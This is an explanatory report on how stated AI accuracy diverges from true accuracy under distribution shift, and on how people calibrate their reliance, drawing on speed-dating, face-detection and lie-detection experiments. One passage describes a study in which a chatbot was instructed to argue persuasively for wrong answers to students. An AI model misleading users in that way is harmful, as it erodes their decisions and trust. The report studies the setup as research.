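# Stated and true AI accuracy under distribution shift, and what the gap does to human trust

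## Accuracy figures, distribution shift and calibrated trust

Accuracy is the share of cases in which an AI system gives the correct output. Developers usually report it as a single percentage, measured on a particular set of test data, and many users know little else about a system before they start using it. The system may be right much less often on different data, and people who keep following it as before will then make mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Machine learning researchers study why a model's accuracy changes from one set of data to another. Researchers on trust in automation, who were studying autopilots and factory controls long before modern AI, ask how people decide when to depend on a machine.

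Stated accuracy is the figure that a developer or seller gives to users. True accuracy is the share of correct outputs on the data the system receives in use, and observed accuracy is that share among the limited number of cases where a user has learned the right answer. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, point out that a person deciding how far to trust a model has little information besides its stated accuracy, a few of its predictions and some knowledge of the subject. Their experiments also showed that stated accuracy changes how often people follow a model, so a wrong figure can change their decisions.

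### What a test score measures

To measure accuracy, developers keep part of their data back from training. They run the finished model on these held-out data and count the correct outputs. For a model f and n held-out cases, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the score is

accuracy = (number of cases where f(x) = y) / n

Statisticians treat the score as an estimate of how often the model would be right over an endless supply of cases from the same source. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out three conditions that together justify this. The test cases must be independent of the model, so they can't be used to train it. They must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, meaning one stable population of cases. There must also be enough of them. With a thousand cases and a score of 89%, the standard error is about one percentage point.

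These conditions support a conclusion only about the population the test data came from. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, and the test contains 80% easy cases. Its score is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 65 = 89%. If the same model is then used in an office where only 30% of the cases are easy, its accuracy there is 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 65 = 74%, even though its success rate on each type of case is unchanged. The 89% depended on the mix of cases in the test as well as on the model, so ten thousand more test cases from the same source would have given about the same score.

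A person who is right 80% of the time on both easy and hard cases, and who must either always follow this model or always ignore it, should follow it if the cases resemble the test. In the office, the same person is more accurate without it. The better choice changes when the share of easy cases crosses one half, and that share can't be worked out from the headline figure.

Drops of this size occur in practice. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers have used for years to rank image classifiers. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt it, following the original collection procedure, and well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the images. Years of tuning to the old test set could also have caused a drop, but that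 explanation doesn't fit well with the gap being narrower for newer and more accurate models. The models kept their ranking, so a buyer could still use the old scores to choose between two of them, but a user could not rely on those scores when deciding whether to overrule a model.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The standard way to classify shifts is by which part of the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed.

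Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for any given input does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". The move from the test to the office in the example above is also a mild covariate shift, since the test included every kind of input found in the office.

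Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is, without a change in what cases with that answer look like. Flu causes the same fever and cough in July as in January, but far fewer people with a fever and a cough have flu in July. Developers can create this shift themselves by balancing a data set so that it has as many positive cases as negative ones. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, this can help a model learn to tell the two apart, but the resulting error rate will not carry over to unbalanced real-world data.

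With concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so a translation system that picks the natural word in one state picks an odd one in another. Another example, from the Carnegie Mellon University notes, is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. It stopped working after a while because the relation between how many people searched for certain words and how many were ill had changed.

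Real shifts tend to combine several kinds of change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) examines a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. To explain the drop, the paper's method compares the model's errors in the two states on the kinds of people common in both. If the model already made many errors on some of these people in West Virginia, part of the drop comes from Maryland having more of them. If the model does worse on the same kinds of people in Maryland, the link between their characteristics and employment has changed. The rest of the drop comes from people who are common in Maryland but rare in West Virginia. Reweighting the old data may be enough when Maryland simply has more of the hard cases, but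 a changed link may call for new data or different input variables.

If only the mix of cases changes, users' knowledge of which cases are easy for the model still holds. Concept shift can make that knowledge wrong, because the model may now fail on cases that look exactly like the ones it used to get right. Concept shift is apparently not rare. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found it to be the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real examples.

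### Three ways to overstate accuracy

A stated accuracy may have been wrong from the start, either because the developer ran no proper test or because the test was flawed. The Carnegie Mellon University notes list examples, from accidentally using test data while setting up the model to deliberately reverse-engineering the test set in a contest. Such a figure does not hold even for fresh cases from the same source, so a proper retest on those cases will reveal the error.

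An accuracy figure may also be correct for the test data but wrong for other data, as with the 89% model and the employment model in Maryland. Nobody has necessarily done anything wrong, and repeating the test on the same data will confirm the figure every time. The Carnegie Mellon University notes say that cross-validation, which tests a model on successive portions of one data set, likewise cannot detect a shift, because that requires comparing different data sets.

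The developer may instead have measured the figure on a favorable selection of cases. The model in the example would score 95% if tested only on easy cases. The selection may be accidental. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without any information about the disease. The Carnegie Mellon University notes describe a student project in which a classifier of biopsy images did well in cross-validation but failed on new samples. The pathologists had lit all the healthy tissue from the left and all the diseased tissue from the right, and the classifier had learned to detect the direction of the light.

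A favorable selection is not always clearly distinct from an ordinary shift, since both leave a figure that is correct for the test data. But an ordinary test set fairly represents some population that the system might serve, while a favorable selection makes the task easier than it would be in any real setting. Samples chosen for convenience are common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, and found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling. This does not prove that the scores are too high, but it leaves unclear which population they describe.

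### Trust and reliance

Researchers measure trust and reliance differently. Trust is an attitude or belief about how far one can depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Operators may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because they lack the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

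The two most common behavioral measures compare a person's answers with the model's. Yin and colleagues define the agreement fraction as the share of all tasks on which the person's final answer matches the model's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer.

The agreement fraction is easy to misread because people can agree with the model without relying on it. Suppose the questions in the office are yes-or-no, and that within each type of case the person and the model make mistakes independently. Someone who ignores the model will still agree with it on 64% of tasks, because both are often right. Someone who follows it only on easy cases will agree with it on 71%. The two people's switch fractions, 0% and 19%, differ much more clearly. For the same reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that researchers cannot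 infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

Neither fraction measures whether a person was wise to follow the model. Over-reliance means following a system where one's own judgment would do better, and under-reliance means rejecting it where the system would do better. Researchers do not agree on how to count them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Another ten measured whether people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice, and whether people whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice. Both methods judge a decision by its outcome, so they can penalize a sensible one. In the office, a person who overrules the model on a hard case is choosing an 80% chance of being right over a 65% chance. If the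 model happens to be right this time, the decision counts as under-reliance, although it was a good one.

### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See describe several dimensions of the match between trust and a system's abilities. One is calibration, the correspondence between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it leads to misuse. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capability, and it leads people to reject help they could have used.

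Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. If a model is right 74% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on some cases and 65% on others, a user who expects 74% accuracy on every case has well-calibrated trust overall but no resolution.

Lee and See add specificity, which includes how quickly trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations. A user whose trust stays at 89% after the move from the test setting to the office lacks this specificity. In its fullest sense, researchers use "calibrated trust" to mean trust that matches true accuracy and changes with it. A corrected headline figure can help users calibrate their trust, but it doesn't improve resolution.

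### Relying at the wrong rate and relying in the wrong places

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, quantify a similar distinction. They start from experimental results that seem to conflict. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, it looks as if they should have followed the advice more. But when researchers examine the same results case by case, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much.

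Their solution is to compare real people with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's, and has to pick one. The *baseline* is the score from always picking the same source, whichever is better. The *benchmark* is the best score available from choosing case by case. In the running example these are the figures:

| What the person does | Test setting (80% easy) | Office (30% easy) |
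|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 89% | 74% |
| Always ignores the model | 80% | 80% |
| Follows it on easy cases only | 92% | 84.5% |

In the office the baseline is 80% and the benchmark 84.5%, so sensible use of the model can add at most 4.5 points. Guo and colleagues then measure a person's reliance level, the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and calculate what a rational decision-maker would score at the same level. The benchmark minus that score is *reliance loss*, the points lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. That score minus the person's actual score is *discrimination loss*, the points lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the possible gain, here 4.5 points, so that results from different experiments can be compared.

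Three people in the office might use the model differently. The first believes the 89% figure, follows the model every time and scores 74%. All of the 10.5 points lost are reliance loss. The second follows the model in 19% of disagreements, which is exactly the ideal rate, but picks those disagreements at random. This person has no reliance loss but scores 78.8%, which is lower than the score of someone who switches the model off. The third learns that the true figure is 74%, stops following the model and scores 80%. On Guo and colleagues' definition, this person now under-relies on the model, but following it more often would lower their score unless they also knew when to follow it.

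Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of published experiments suggests that this happens in practice. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from the American law school admission test, using a model about as accurate as the people themselves. They found no measurable benefit from adding explanations to the advice, and suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the model more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably overstates that loss, because it assumes a rational decision-maker who knows more than anyone could have known, but a more cautious version supported the same conclusions.

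Another reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, found a lower discrimination loss among participants who saw the model's accuracy next to its predictions than among those who saw a heatmap of important words. An overall accuracy figure may therefore help people somewhat to decide when to follow a model. However, the model was consistently better than the participants, so they had little to gain from deciding case by case whether to follow it.

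In a setting like the office, correcting the headline figure takes the person from 74% to 80%, and the last 4.5 points depend on knowing where the model fails. To use that knowledge while they work, people must be able to recognize a hard case when they see one. Confidence scores, the model's estimates of the chance that each output is correct, may not identify these cases reliably because they can also be wrong under distribution shift. The best strategy also depends on where the person is weak. If the person were right on only 60% of hard cases, the model's 65% would be better there too, and following it everywhere would make sense despite its lower accuracy.

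## The speed-dating experiments: stated accuracy against observed accuracy

A system's stated accuracy may differ from the accuracy a person observes over a few cases. Yin and colleagues tested how people weigh the two figures in three randomized experiments with almost 3,800 participants in total. They varied each figure separately to measure its effect on how much people relied on the system.

### The task and the feedback screen

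Participants predicted whether a person at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. The events were real and the daters had recorded their own answers, so the researchers could score every prediction. For each date, participants saw basic facts about both people, how much the dater valued six qualities such as sincerity and ambition, and how the dater had rated the other person on those qualities. They answered yes or no, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

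Each participant made 40 predictions in two phases of 20. They never learned whether a particular answer was right, but between the phases a screen showed them their own accuracy and the model's on the first 20 tasks, so they knew the model's observed accuracy only in the second phase. Yin and colleagues calculated the agreement fraction and the switch fraction for each phase. At the end, they asked participants to rate from one to ten how much they had trusted the model in each phase.

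The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues randomly gave each of 1,994 people either no accuracy figure or a figure of 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The instructions presented the figure as the model's accuracy on a large data set of speed daters, and it appeared again with every prediction.

All four stated accuracy figures were true, unlike the deliberately false ones that some other researchers have used. Yin and colleagues built four models of different types and tested them on 500 held-out speed daters. All four models made the same predictions on the experiment's 40 tasks, which the researchers chose so that 80% of the predictions were right in each phase. Any systematic difference in reliance between the groups therefore came from the stated figure.

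| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy in phase 1 | Did the stated figure still affect reliance after feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but much less |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Yes after 100%; no detectable effect after 55% |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, even after 55% |

### Reliance before and after feedback

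*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that in the first phase of experiment 1, people who saw no accuracy figure gave final answers that matched the model's on about 75% of tasks. They switched in about 30% of initial disagreements. People who read a figure of 60% or 70% behaved much the same, so even a stated accuracy of 60% did not make people more cautious. A figure of 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%.

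He and colleagues got a similar result in an experiment where people judged loan applications with advice from an AI system. Ninety-two participants read that the system was 75% accurate and 87 read nothing about its accuracy, and the two groups relied on it about equally. That figure is close to the range in which Yin and colleagues had also found no effect.

Yin et al. report the size of each effect as eta squared, the share of all the variation between people that comes from which group they were in. For the switch fraction, eta squared fell from 0.061 before the feedback screen to 0.014 after it, so the stated figure explained only about 6% of the variation in switching before feedback and less than a quarter as much afterward. Eta squared also fell from 0.036 to 0.007 for the agreement fraction and from 0.049 to 0.008 for self-reported trust. All these effects were statistically significant,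 so people had not discarded the stated figure. After feedback, the 70% group no longer differed significantly from the 90% and 95% groups, and almost all the clear differences left were between those two and the 60% group. He et al. say the observed figure canceled the effect of the stated one, which goes further than the data.

Yin and colleagues paid everyone $1.50 and randomly offered some people another 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4. The bonus had no detectable effect on how often people followed the model or how strongly they reacted to its stated accuracy. This answers the objection that participants were too bored to think about the number, at least for stakes of a few dollars.

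### A poor score or a perfect one

In experiment 1, everyone saw the model get 80% of tasks right. For the second experiment, Yin and colleagues recruited 757 new people, told them the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and picked tasks on which it was right either 55% or 100% of the time. In the first phase, the higher stated accuracy raised reliance in both the 55% and 100% conditions. In the second phase, it still raised reliance among people who had just seen the model score 100%. Among those who had seen it score 55%, the difference between the two stated-accuracy groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.52 for the switch fraction).

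The two versions used different tasks, so this experiment couldn't isolate the effect of observed accuracy. The third experiment avoided this problem by giving all 1,042 participants the same 40 tasks. In the first phase, the predictions they saw were right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on their group. In the second phase, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. People who had seen higher accuracy in the first phase followed the model more often in the second, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

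Stated accuracy still mattered in the second phase of experiment 3, even for people who had seen the model score 55%, which conflicts with experiment 2. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the stated figures were further apart in experiment 3 (50% and 90%) than in experiment 2 (60% and 90%), and the effect of a bigger gap is easier to detect. They may be right, but the experiments also differed in other ways. An accuracy of 50% on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, so people given the lower figure in experiment 3 were in effect told that the model was useless. The model was also right more often in the second phase of experiment 3 (80%, against 55% in experiment 2), and people may have been more willing to follow a model with a high stated accuracy when its answers looked sensible. Sample size is an unlikely explanation, because experiment 3 had slightly fewer people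 per group.

Yin and colleagues write in their summary that stated accuracy has at most a very small effect after people observe low accuracy. That doesn't fit well with their third experiment, where they call the effect substantial. It seems safer to say that low observed accuracy weakens the effect of stated accuracy, but these experiments did not establish by how much.

### Why reliance rose after disappointing feedback

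In experiment 1, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate then learned that it had been right on only 80% of their tasks. Their reliance on it did not fall, although one would expect it to. The agreement fraction rose significantly in all ten groups (five levels of stated accuracy, each with and without the bonus). The switch fraction also rose in all ten, but in three of the four groups with a stated accuracy of 90% or 95%, the rise was too small to be significant.

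Yin and colleagues considered three ways people might update their trust in the model. One was that people might compare its observed accuracy with its stated accuracy and rely on it less if it fell short. Experiment 1 counts against this, because the 90% and 95% groups should then have followed the model less in the second phase, and they did not.

People might instead compare the model's stated accuracy with their own score, which they first learned on the feedback screen. To test this, Yin and colleagues looked at the 176 people who scored above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed 80%, such as someone who read 60%, scored 70% and then saw the model score 80%. If people were making this comparison, these people should have relied on the model less afterward. But their switch fraction rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group. The rise was significant in the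 two groups with a stated accuracy of 60%, which each had more than 70 such people, but not in the two with a stated accuracy of 70%, which had 14 and 16.

The remaining explanation is that people compare the model's observed accuracy with their own, and rely on it more if it did better. This fits the general rise, because only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) had been at least as accurate as the model in the first phase. Someone who scored 65% and expected the model to reach 95% may be disappointed by 80%, but the same screen also shows that the model was more accurate than they were.

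Earlier experiments, including work by Dietvorst and colleagues, had found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them. Participants here saw only the model's total score beside their own, which was usually worse, and not its individual mistakes. This may be why they reacted differently.

The case for the third explanation is still fairly weak. Yin and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory, and too few people outscored the model to provide much evidence on whether such people come to rely on it less. The experiment also had no group that went through both phases without a feedback screen, so some of the rise could have come from people tiring and accepting the model's answers more readily. Fatigue can't be the only cause, though, because people who saw different scores in Experiment 3 went on to behave differently.

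One subgroup in experiment 2 was an exception. These people read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and had themselves scored below 55%. Since the model had outscored them, they should have relied on it more, but their reliance did not change significantly. Their agreement fraction rose by 1.7 points, their switch fraction fell by 1.2 points, and their self-reported trust fell slightly. Yin and colleagues suggest that a large gap between stated and observed accuracy can offset the effect of people comparing the model with themselves. If so, overstating a model's accuracy can make people rely on it less than they otherwise would. The finding rests on one subgroup, though, and someone who had scored 50% would have gained only about five points by deferring to the model.

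It makes sense for people to compare their own accuracy with a model's when deciding whether to follow it, but many can't make that comparison without help. In an experiment by He and colleagues, participants judging loans were right in 52% of cases on average, while the system was right in seven of the ten cases. The participants still rejected its correct advice about as often as they accepted its wrong advice. He and colleagues think the participants overestimated their own skill. Yin and colleagues propose asking people to make some predictions on their own before they use a model, so they can learn how accurate they are.

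### What a reasonable user should conclude from twenty cases

Twenty cases are a small sample. If a model's long-run accuracy is 80%, its score on 20 cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will get 16 or fewer right about one time in eight, and one with a true accuracy of 70% will get 16 or more right about one time in four. The 80% on the feedback screen was therefore compatible with a stated accuracy of either 90% or 70%.

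The held-out test behind each stated figure was 25 times larger. A score of 90% on 500 cases means 450 right. If a user then sees the model get 11 out of 20 right, the obvious step is to pool the two samples:

(450 + 11) / (500 + 20) = 88.7%

This calculation implies that a user who has just watched the model do little better than chance should still believe it is right 89% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the 20 new cases come from the same population as the 500 old ones, and the new score is evidence against that. If the model's accuracy on the new cases were 90%, it would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about 6 times in 100,000. A distribution shift is a much better explanation than bad luck, and after a shift, accuracy on the old cases may be a poor guide to accuracy on the new ones.

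Suppose a more careful user starts out thinking there is a 1-in-20 chance that the model's accuracy on the new cases differs from the stated figure, and that if it does, any accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If there has been a shift, every score from 0 to 20 is then equally likely, so the probability of exactly 11 right is 1/21, or about 0.048. If there hasn't, the probability is about 0.00005. The score is about 900 times as likely with a shift as without one, which turns odds of 19 to 1 against a shift into odds of about 48 to 1 in favor. The user should now expect the model to be right about 55% of the time.

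The same method gives these results for some of the combinations that Yin and colleagues used:

| Stated accuracy | Score on 20 cases | Chance of a score this far off, or further, if the stated figure holds | Estimate from pooling all 520 cases | Estimate allowing for a 1-in-20 chance of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16 right | 1.6% | 94% | 92% |
| 90% | 16 right | 13% | 90% | 89% |
| 60% | 16 right | 5% | 61% | 62% |
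| 90% | 11 right | 0.006% | 89% | 55% |
| 60% | 11 right | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The 1-in-20 starting chance of a shift is a guess. It has little influence when the score is close to the stated accuracy, and a very bad score can outweigh even a much lower starting chance. A user who started at 1 in 1,000 would still think a shift was about as likely as not after seeing a model with a stated accuracy of 90% get 11 out of 20 right.

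By this standard, people were right to ignore the difference between a stated 60% and a stated 90% after seeing the model score 55%. After a score of 80%, they seem to have given the stated figure too little weight. They should then have expected about 62% accuracy from the model with a stated 60% and 89% from the model with a stated 90%. For most people, the first model would not be worth following and the second would be worth following nearly always, but participants' behavior differed only slightly between the two.

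The calculation leaves out one piece of evidence participants had, which was their own score on the same 20 tasks. If those tasks happened to be easy, both scores would be too high, but the model's lead could still be real. The lead is also uncertain. If a person scores 65% and the model 80%, and their mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, nearly as large as the 15-point difference.

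A run of 20 cases can also mislead people about the next 20. In experiment 3, the model was right on 80% of the second-phase tasks for everyone, including those who had just seen it score 55%. Anyone in that group who then stopped following it probably scored lower as a result, since few people in experiment 1 had matched a score of 80%. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly give up on an accurate model because its first few predictions in use happen to be poor.

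### How far people move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's stated beliefs with a similar calculation. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten tasks of each kind. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The benchmark treats a person's starting belief as if it were worth S earlier cases:

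new estimate = (S × starting belief + number right) / (S + number of cases)

With S at 500, this is the pooling calculation above. Someone who gives a stated accuracy of 90% the weight of only ten cases would lower their estimate to 67% after seeing 11 correct answers out of 20. Biswas and colleagues worked out S for each person by asking them beforehand what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. People then revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own answers implied.

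In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates behind that average did not change after feedback, while the rest changed by close to the full amount the formula calls for. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone ignored the evidence, because people may round their answers or not bother to move a slider for a small change of mind. Still, participants who got feedback one case at a time usually reported no change, while in the speed-dating experiments a single summary of 20 cases shifted behavior. The studies measured different things, so this is only a hint that a running total is easier to use than a stream of individual results.

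### Users without a feedback screen

Yin and colleagues caution against applying their results to experts or to high-stakes decisions, such as a doctor's. Predicting the outcome of a speed date requires no training, and a wrong answer cost participants at most 10 cents. The experiment took one short session, so it can't show how long people need to notice that a model is doing worse than its stated accuracy. The model also gave only yes-or-no answers, without the confidence scores that Rechkemmer and Yin later studied alongside accuracy in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022).

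The feedback screen is probably the biggest difference from ordinary use. It gave people a correct score for the model and for themselves, promptly and without effort on their part. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains why such feedback is rare. People mostly ask AI systems about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard to spot. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things. Some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer. A decision can also make the advice behind it impossible to check, since a college that rejects an applicant on a model's advice will never find out how that applicant would have done.

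Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by having students discuss science and logic questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Among students who had learned the right answer after each conversation, the chatbot succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Among students without feedback, it succeeded 38% of the time if it had been right and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that was not significant. Although a persuasive chatbot is a harder test than advice that is only a yes or no, these students had no usable observed accuracy.

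Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, returned to the speed-dating task with 301 people, who were told nothing about the model's accuracy. They built three versions of the model, each correct on 70% of the first 20 tasks. On 40%, 70% or 100% of those tasks, depending on the version, the model gave the answer that most people give with confidence. The more the model had agreed with people, the more they later relied on it, including on tasks where it was wrong. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first phase. Reliance then depended mainly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect.

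Agreement with a user's confident answers is a reasonable clue to a model's accuracy when those answers are usually right. But if the user and the model make the same mistakes, the user counts the model's errors as evidence that it is accurate.

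## False accuracy labels and how people read the number

The first speed-dating experiment showed people only accuracy figures that were true of a real model. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) gave some participants false figures. They showed different people the same model with different stated accuracies, so that any difference in behavior would come from the figure alone.

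### True and false labels on the same model

Participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, had to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. Each judged 18 faces without help, six real and twelve synthetic, and then 18 more with a model's prediction shown above the picture. They had to spend at least ten seconds on each face and mark the regions they based their decision on.

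One model was a neural network that was right 60% of the time. For the other, the researchers generated answers that were right 90% of the time, without using a network. In the last part of the study, people also read the sentence "This AI generates a correct decision X% of the time", where X was 60 or 90. Fifty people saw each combination of model and label. Other participants had used the same two models without a label.

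| Model's true accuracy | Label | Agreement with the model | Users' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 60% (true) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | None | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% (true) | 65.4% | 65.2% |

Calling the weaker model 90% accurate raised agreement by 3.9 percentage points, and calling the stronger one 60% accurate lowered it by 3.0. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people take the label into account. They report no significance test for these differences, but their standard deviations allow a rough one. For the 60% model, individual agreement rates had a standard deviation of 12.9 points under the true label and 16.7 under the false one, so the standard error of the difference is

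√(12.9² / 50 + 16.7² / 50) = 3.0 points

The observed difference is 1.3 times its standard error. For the 90% model, the standard error is 2.3 points and the ratio is also 1.3. If labels had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Averaging the two comparisons gives an effect of 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.9, which is stronger evidence but falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment suggests but does not establish that false labels change how often people go along with a model. Reliably detecting an effect of this size would require more than 200 people in each group.

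The 60% label seems to have made no difference. With either model, people who read it behaved almost exactly like people who saw no label. Yin and colleagues had found the same for their 60% figure before participants received feedback.

Participants saw the model's verdict before giving any answer of their own, so the switch fraction can only be estimated. People working alone were right on about 56.5% of the faces. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the 60% model would agree with it on 51% of faces, if their mistakes were independent of the model's. The actual agreement rates imply that people shown the true label deferred to the 60% model in about 9% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, compared with 17% for people shown the false label. With the 90% model, people deferred in only about 23% of such cases even under the true label, and in 16% under the false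 one.

Boyd and colleagues also conclude that people can sense how good a model is, regardless of its label. Their evidence is that agreement was about six points higher with the 90% model than with the 60% model when both carried the same label. About four of those six points would appear even if people ignored both models, because people who are usually right agree more often with a more accurate model.

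Better support comes from a separate group who used an unlabeled model that was right only 10% of the time. By the same estimate, they deferred to the model in about 5% of disagreements, compared with 17% for people using the unlabeled 90% model. People using the 10% model probably noticed its errors on the easy faces. Two of the six face generators produced images so crude that people working alone recognized them as fake at least 90% of the time, so a model that called those faces real was obviously unreliable.

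### When a false label costs accuracy

The false label of 90% did not measurably reduce users' accuracy. They were right on 60.8% of faces, against 59.6% for people who read the true figure, a difference well within chance. The weaker model was about as accurate as its users, who scored 56.5% on their own. When the two disagreed, the model was right about 54% of the time, so adopting its answer helped only slightly. At that rate, a 3.9-point increase in agreement with the model should raise accuracy by only 0.3 points.

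Understating the stronger model's accuracy was potentially more harmful. That model was right in about 87% of its disagreements with users, so each point of lost agreement should lower users' accuracy by about three-quarters of a point. Agreement fell by three points, which should lower accuracy by 2.3 points. The observed loss was 2.8 points, although with groups of this size that could also be chance.

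*Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains more generally why the same push toward accepting advice can help or hurt. It treats a person receiving advice like someone trying to detect a faint signal. The hit rate is the share of correct advice the person follows, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they follow. Both rates rise when the person becomes more willing to accept advice. This improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

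A false label can make people more willing to accept advice, but it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. Its effect on their accuracy therefore depends on how the model's accuracy compares with their own. If the weaker model had been right on only 40% of faces, the same 3.9-point increase in agreement would have lowered users' accuracy by about 1.3 points.

### Two lie-detection experiments

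Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested AI advisors that were worse than their users. Some participants learned the AI's true accuracy, others learned nothing about it, and no one received a false figure. The second group's own guesses about its accuracy still worked much like a false label.

The material came from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. The real one had to answer questions truthfully, and the other two could lie. On Prolific, 545 people read transcripts of five episodes and picked the contestant they believed. They then saw an AI's choice for each episode and could keep their own answer or take the AI's. They earned $3 if their final answer on one randomly chosen episode was correct.

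The AI's choices came from a system built on the language model GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of 132 episodes. The researchers created three advisors by selecting five of the system's episodes for each. The poor advisor was right on one, the middling one on two and the good one on three. Informed participants read the score as both a count and a percentage, such as one set in five, or 20%.

| AI's accuracy | Took the AI's answer: accuracy hidden | Took the AI's answer: accuracy told | Own accuracy before and after advice: hidden | Own accuracy before and after advice: told |
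|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.5% | 13.6% | 30.1%, then 25.5% | 25.5%, then 25.1% |
| 40% | 24.3% | 17.1% | 39.8%, then 37.5% | 41.8%, then 44.0% |
| 60% | 24.9% | 22.9% | 37.4%, then 47.9% | 36.2%, then 46.2% |

The columns on taking the AI's answer show changed answers as a share of all episodes. The total includes episodes where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so these figures are lower than the switch fraction would be.

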